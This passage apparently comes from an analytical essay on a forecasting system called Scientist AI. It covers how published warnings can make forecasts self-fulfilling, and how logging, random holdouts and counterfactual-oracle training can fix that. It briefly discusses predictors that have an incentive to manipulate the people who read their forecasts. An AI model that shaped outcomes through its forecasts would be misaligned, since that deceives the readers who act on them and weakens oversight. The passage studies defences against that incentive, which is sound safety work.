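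The Guardrail's decisions also determine what the next run can learn. If it releases the warning, the outcome will be equally probable under M and F, so the next posterior will contain the same error, which can last indefinitely. If it withholds the warning, the outcome can help distinguish M from F. Suppose the posterior favoured M but F was true. The Guardrail would withhold its warnings, 60% of the banks left without one would fail, and each failure would multiply the odds of F over M by 12. On average, each of these banks would provide about 1.65 bits of evidence for F, and a later run would soon resume the warnings. Retraining therefore tends to correct errors that lead the Guardrail to withhold warnings.

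That is a reason to set a low threshold when the system is new, but silence can also cause harm. A bank that really is frail might have survived if its regulator had been warned. Bengio and colleagues compare harm only with the harm expected under silence, and they note that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis.

### Logging, withholding and unread forecasts

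Logging every published answer is the cheapest remedy, and the others depend on it. Scientist AI's answer variables already include a marker for withheld answers, so one log could cover those as well as warnings. It should also record when people could read each answer and, where possible, how many did. Storage would cost little, but privacy could be a serious problem when the answers concern patients or other individuals.

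If every bank receives a warning, a log alone isn't enough to tell M from F. The Guardrail will withhold some answers anyway, but those will be the ones that look most dangerous, and the banks they concern may differ from the rest. To distinguish M from F, the Scaffold would have to withhold at random some of the answers it would otherwise publish.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, recommend something similar for the risk scores that guide medical care. Part of the population, the holdout set, receives no interventions based on the score, and developers use data from this group to update the score. A larger holdout set gives a better score but leaves more people without the score's benefits. The paper gives methods for finding the best size and demonstrates them on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

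In the bank example, few warnings would need to be withheld. If M is true and starts ten bits behind F, withholding ten warnings at random has a 60% chance of putting M ahead, and withholding twenty, which covers 2% of the 1,000 banks, has a 98% chance. But each group of banks that might react differently could need its own withheld warnings, and the operators would have to keep withholding some as people's reactions changed.

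A stricter remedy is to train only on forecasts that nobody read. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual Oracle" (*Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, 2017) works this way. Occasionally, a random event hides an answer from everyone, and an automated system later scores it against the outcome. The oracle gets no score for answers that people see, so its best policy is to report what would happen if nobody read its answer.

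They wanted to remove any incentive to manipulate people. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to show that the incentive disappears because the score depends only on a world in which nobody reads the answer. Scientist AI is not supposed to have this incentive anyway. If developers retrain it, unread forecasts would be valuable for the silent cases they provide.

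Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. After a forecast was published, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if no forecast were published.

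Retraining on the published outcomes would have had the opposite result. By the same formula, the forecast for that company would have risen from 6 to 7.8, then to about 8.9, and eventually to 10.5. The published forecast would then have been accurate, but 75% higher than the company's profit would have been if no forecast had been published.

In the bank example, training only on unread forecasts would refute F, because silent banks rarely fail. But S and M both give silent banks a 5% chance of failure, so the data could never separate them, and S would stay more probable because it is shorter. The predictor would then wrongly conclude that warnings are harmless. The Scaffold might do little damage, since it would have no reason to publish a high risk of failure. But LawZero also wants Scientist AI to check the actions of other AI systems, and the Guardrail would approve an alarming warning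 that one of those systems proposed to send. A retrained predictor needs the outcomes of both published and withheld answers, labeled by whether each answer was published.

Some questions also have no useful outcome when the answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. Even if the answer is hidden, someone has to give the treatment, or the automated system has no result to score. Similarly, when a prognosis after cardiac arrest is hidden, the patient's outcome is informative only if doctors continue life support.

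*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which answers are hidden only inside the system's model of the world. People can then read every answer, but the predictor gets no evidence from real cases of silence. It would have to calculate what happens in silence from its existing theories, and if it relied on F, it would still answer 60%.

Hiding a predictor's answer also doesn't stop other forecasts from influencing the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if operators hide one oracle's answer and then ask a second oracle the same question, the first will learn about a world where people read the second one's answer. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* extended this to oracles that different groups build independently. Each oracle might train only on cases where its own answer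 was hidden, yet still learn from outcomes that the others had influenced. The groups could avoid this by using a shared random draw to hide all their answers at once, but competing companies might not agree to that.

With retraining, a system's own earlier runs can cause the same problem. If the second run withholds its answer about a bank while newspapers still quote the first run's warning, depositors may react to that warning. The second run's log would show no published answer, so the predictor could treat a failure that the first run caused as evidence that the bank was frail. To prevent this, the operators would have to link the logs of all runs and reserve some subjects on which no version of the system had ever published an answer.
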